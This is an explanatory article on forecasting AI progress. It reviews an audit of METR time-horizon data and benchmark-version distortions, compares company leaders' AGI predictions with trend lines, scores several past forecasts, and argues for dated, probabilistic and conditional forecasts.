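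Some of this gap may come from how Costa did the audit. METR measured several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, before it revised its tasks in January 2026. Costa used results from the revised tasks, which may be why no open-weight system in the audit has a time horizon.

METR also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. Costa calculates that the results are as concentrated as if they came from fewer than two equally important sources. A flaw in METR's tasks or scoring could affect all 52 results, so a forecaster who treats them as independent will be too confident. The problem is probably smaller than the 73% share implies, because METR measured 26 of the systems at two success rates, which would account for all 52 results. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%.

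The audit's most useful finding for forecasters is that switching from the old version of METR's tasks to the new one can look like faster progress. Costa compared the time horizons of seven models on both versions, using a logarithmic scale, and found a slope of 1.206. A slope of 1 would mean that time horizons grew by the same factor on both versions. At 1.206, a tenfold increase on the old version becomes a 16-fold increase on the new one.

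This may explain most of the change in METR's doubling time for models since 2023, which fell from 165 to 131 days with the new tasks. Dividing 165 by the slope of 1.206 gives 137 days. But the slope is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so the tenfold increase could become anything from 10.5-fold to 25-fold. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models tested on both versions.

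Links between other tests are no more reliable. Costa compared six models' scores on the MMLU benchmark with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. The slope of the relationship ranged from 0.98 to 1.98, depending on the mathematical scale. Joining the two tests into one trend could therefore show almost no distortion or a doubling, and the scores alone do not show which scale is right.

Costa recommends that anyone who publishes a dated forecast state the exact target, the version of the benchmark, the software and computing budget used in the tests, and how far the sources depend on one another. Forecasters should also decide in advance how they will check the method against past results.

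Costa selected the systems and graded the evidence without a co-author to question those decisions. Costa acknowledges that the sample leaves out some AI systems, including four that the paper names, so its percentages may not hold for the whole field. The method for comparing versions treats the old scores as exact, although METR's intervals are wide. AI companies also have private data that could support better forecasts than the public can make. The data and code are public, so others can repeat the analysis with different choices.

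### Dates from company leaders

In January 2025 the heads of three leading AI companies made widely quoted statements about how close advanced AI was. The table compares these statements with the two trends, starting from a 40-hour time horizon in November 2026. It also includes the range that Sarma and colleagues attribute to some company leaders in early 2026.

| Speaker and wording | Period implied | Time horizon at the end, doubling every 3.6 months | Time horizon at the end, doubling every 7 months |
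|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI: "we are now confident we know how to build AGI" | None | – | – |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: "powerful capabilities" in the next two to three years | January 2027 to January 2028 | 3.5 working months | 1 working month |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind: "probably three to five years away" | January 2028 to January 2030 | 30 working years | 10 working months |
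| Some company leaders, early 2026: AGI in one to four years | Early 2027 to early 2030 | 30 working years | 10 working months |

None of these periods has ended, so none of the predictions has failed. Altman's statement has no date, so it cannot fail as a forecast. Amodei's has one, but "powerful capabilities" is vague enough that people could already disagree about whether the prediction has come true. One person could cite GPT-6 Astra's ability to do a week's work, and another could cite Epoch AI's finding that no model met its standard for employees.

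The trends do not settle the matter either, because the two paces give time horizons that differ by a factor of about 35 by January 2030. Even if everyone agreed on the pace, they would still have to decide what time horizon counts as AGI.

In a survey of AI researchers, the predicted date depended heavily on the definition. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of work. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the previous survey. Hassabis had also shortened his estimate since the previous autumn, when he said AGI could come in as little as ten years, whereas predicted dates for fusion have mostly moved later.

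### Forecasts that people can now score

Several forecasts of time horizons were specific enough to check, and some were too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but she raised her forecast a little in case progress had sped up.

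Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only a month later, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. Her new guess was over 100 hours. The work week reported in November is well above her first median but well below her new guess. That report may not include the strongest models of the year, so her new guess could still be right.

*METR Time Horizons* also underestimated progress in 2026, at least so far. Its best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 and return to one doubling every seven months in 2027. In November the doubling time was reportedly still 3.6 months, so the slowdown has yet to appear. It is too early to test the forecast for 2027.

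*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written in early 2025, described the slowest path to 2035 that its author could argue for. On that path, progress would be especially hard on problems that take people more than a few hours, and AI would make researchers only twice as fast. Models have passed the few-hour limit, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that they may have passed the twofold speedup too. The scenario's prediction that gains would stay concentrated in tidy tasks with clear answers has held up better, since METR still finds models much weaker at work that requires judgement. The author also found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028, but it is too early to check that.

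The fastest forecasts overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have brought an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* also projected faster progress than occurred. In a discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter noted that its curve showed an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, when GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Opus 4.6's was only about 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026. Another pointed out that the scenario's forecast for a programming benchmark was 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best model had 75%.

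These are only a few forecasts, and people are more likely to revisit the ones that surprised them. But these forecasts fit Todd's broader finding that most people underestimated AI progress. Unlike fusion forecasters, AI forecasters have often predicted progress too late, although the boldest have also been too early.

### The case for keeping dates

Planners need dates because preparation takes time. Suppose a government needs 18 months to build a defence against a danger that it expects once models can complete tasks that take a person a working month. If it waits until models are measured at that level, the defence will come too late. An estimate that they could reach it in 7 to 30 months is wide, but it is enough to show that work should start now.

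Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, instead of building a plan around one date. They compare this to military planning, in which officials prepare for a serious crisis without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Forecasters can also learn from dates if they attach probabilities to them. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. In February 2026 Cotra thought there was about a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year, with no humans necessary. Her score at 10% will be 0.1², or 0.01, if this does not happen and 0.9², or 0.81, if it does. Someone who had said 50% would score 0.25 either way.

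One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since unlikely events sometimes happen. Over many forecasts, though, events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has too few settled forecasts to judge anyone this way. Forecasts of what models will do in the next six or twelve months would help, because people could score them before acting on predictions for 2030.

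Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, which show how a date would change under different decisions. In 1995 a fusion forecaster could have shown governments that the date of ignition depended on their decision by giving one date if they built a larger tokamak and another if they did not.
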